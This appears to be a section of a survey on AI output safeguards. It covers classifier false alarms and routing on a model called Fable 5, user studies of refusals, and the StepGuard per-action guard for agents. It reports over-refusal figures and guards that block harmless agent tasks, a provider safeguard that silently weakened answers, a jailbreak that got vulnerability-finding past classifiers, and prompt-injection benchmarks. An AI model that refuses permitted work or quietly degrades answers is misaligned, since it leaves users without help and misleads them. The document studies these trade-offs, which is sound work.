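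At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for requests blocked before any output. By September, it was charging for those blocked by its biology, AI-development and reasoning-extraction classifiers, to deter large-scale attacks. It says false alarms are uncommon in these categories but doesn't publish the rates.

### How often Fable 5's safeguards trigger

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure includes correct alarms, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false alarm. It is also an average over all users. Someone who only wanted help with a novel may never have triggered the safeguards, while a biologist would have triggered them constantly, because Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions.

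A classifier can have a safety margin, meaning that it blocks requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A jailbreak that only slightly fools the classifier will then usually get only harmless requests past it. In an example from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities, which the classifiers should have blocked, though weaker models could find the same ones. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

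In August, a retrained biology classifier reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Under the company's revised rules, Fable could therefore have answered the questions behind roughly 85% of the earlier switches. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

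The next month, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that the interventions were one reason its users wanted to rely less on Claude. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's.

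*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that in independent tests, Fable 5's score on the hardest GPQA science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when testers counted refusals as failures. This implies the safeguards blocked about 40% of the questions. A cautious guard could therefore also lower CARE's unreported GPQA score considerably.

On Agents' Last Exam, which tests longer tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable handled itself and 17.6% for tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The overall score was 22.0%, which implies that about 15% of tasks were diverted if the score is a simple average over tasks. Diverting tasks lowered the score much less than refusing them would have, although the two groups of tasks may have differed in difficulty. The loss is larger where the stronger model has a special advantage. Anthropic found that Fable performed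 about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, because the classifiers sent that work to Opus 4.8.

Another safeguard at launch made answers worse without notifying the user. Anthropic described it in a passage of its technical documentation that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) highlighted. When users asked for help developing advanced AI models, Anthropic would make Fable less effective by methods that included changing the prompt or steering the model's hidden states, which SafeInfer does for safety. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

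Willison reported the next day that Anthropic had apologised after protests and said it would make these safeguards visible. Users who aren't told that an answer has been weakened may trust it, whereas after a refusal or a notice they can rephrase the question or go elsewhere. A count of refusals would also leave out cases where the safeguards weakened the answer to a harmless question.

### How users react to refusals and partial answers

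The most relevant user study, *Let Them Down Easy* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), compares ways of declining a request. In it, 480 people evaluated 3,840 pairs of questions and answers. Partial compliance, which gives general information without the details needed to act on it, reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The style of the answer mattered far more than the user's reason for asking.

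The study supports replacing unsafe text with something useful, which is the aim of rollback and handing over. The researchers also found that six reward models undervalued partial compliance, so reward-guided search, such as ARGS or best-of-n, could steer away from the kind of answer that users dislike least. Nine leading language models rarely gave such answers by themselves.

The participants judged complete answers, so the results don't cover what happens when a model starts to help, stops and apologises. Users could find this more annoying than a refusal because it first raises their hopes, or less annoying because it leaves them with some useful text.

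Hu and colleagues claim that rollback corrects answers seamlessly, but no published study appears to have tested it on users. A fair experiment would show people the same questions with a buffer, a visible withdrawal, a rewritten answer and a plain refusal, and would include harmless questions that trigger false alarms. It would also record whether people noticed the pause and whether they trusted the rest of the answer.

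### Actions that can't be taken back

Language models increasingly work as agents, which use tools to send messages, edit files or make payments. Software can delete the text of a command and restore the KV cache to its earlier state, but it can't unsend an email or recover a deleted file without a copy. The safety check therefore has to finish before the action starts, even if the provider shows ordinary text first and withdraws it later.

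When another model takes over partway through an answer, Anthropic tells developers to keep the text that the first model wrote but drop any unfinished command to a tool in their own app. Bricken and colleagues warn that such a command may be unreadable because it has been cut short. If a tool on Anthropic's servers has already returned a result, Anthropic tells developers to keep both the command and the result in the conversation.

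*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard model with 4 billion parameters to check each action before the agent takes it. The guard reads the user's request, the descriptions of the available tools, everything the agent has done so far and the proposed action. It then classifies the action as safe or unsafe and labels the type of risk.

The researchers trained the guard on groups of four related examples. Three begin identically, but the agent takes a dangerous action in the first, refuses in the second, and in the third recognises the danger and finds a safe way to continue. The fourth uses the same tools for an innocent task, so that the guard doesn't learn to treat a payment tool as dangerous in itself. The first stage of training made the guard too suspicious, and a second stage gave more weight to whichever kind of action, safe or unsafe, the guard was judging less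 accurately.

The table compares the same agent with and without the guard. AgentDojo and AgentDyn test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. AgentHarm measures how far the agent carries out harmful requests from the user.

| Test | Harm, no guard | Harm, StepGuard | Harmless tasks, no guard | Harmless tasks, StepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
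| AgentDojo | 25.1% | 1.2% | 89.7% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn | 21.2% | 9.3% | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| AgentHarm | 22.8 | 3.4 | 70.9% | 52.8% |

The abstract reports an average loss of 2.8 points in completed tasks, which combines a small gain on AgentDojo with a loss of 6.6 points on AgentDyn. The average excludes AgentHarm, where the loss was 18.1 points. Another guard, ShieldAgent, cut the harm score on AgentHarm to 1.3, but the agent then completed only 18.7% of the harmless tasks. Excessive caution is particularly damaging for agents because blocking one step can make a whole task fail.

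False alarms remained common in a small test on records from a different agent system. StepGuard flagged 12 of the 50 records that people had judged safe and missed 6 of the 50 unsafe ones. It judged complete records, so these rates may not hold for single actions. Half of the safe records contained an attack that the agent had resisted, which makes them harder to judge than records of ordinary work.

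Delay is a smaller problem. Each check took 0.6 seconds, and an AgentDojo task needed about four, for a total of 2.5 seconds, or 7% of the task's running time. Users would notice a pause that long in a chat, but it matters less when they have left an agent to work for half a minute.

Zheng and colleagues note that they didn't test attackers who adapt to the guard, and that providers still have to decide what the agent should do after a block. The agent could ask the user to confirm the action, which would let some harmless tasks continue but interrupt the user more often. Providers could also make more actions reversible, for example by holding an email in an outbox for a minute or moving a deleted file to a recycle bin. The action could then still be stopped or undone if the guard raised an alarm late, much as buffered text can be withheld before the user sees it.
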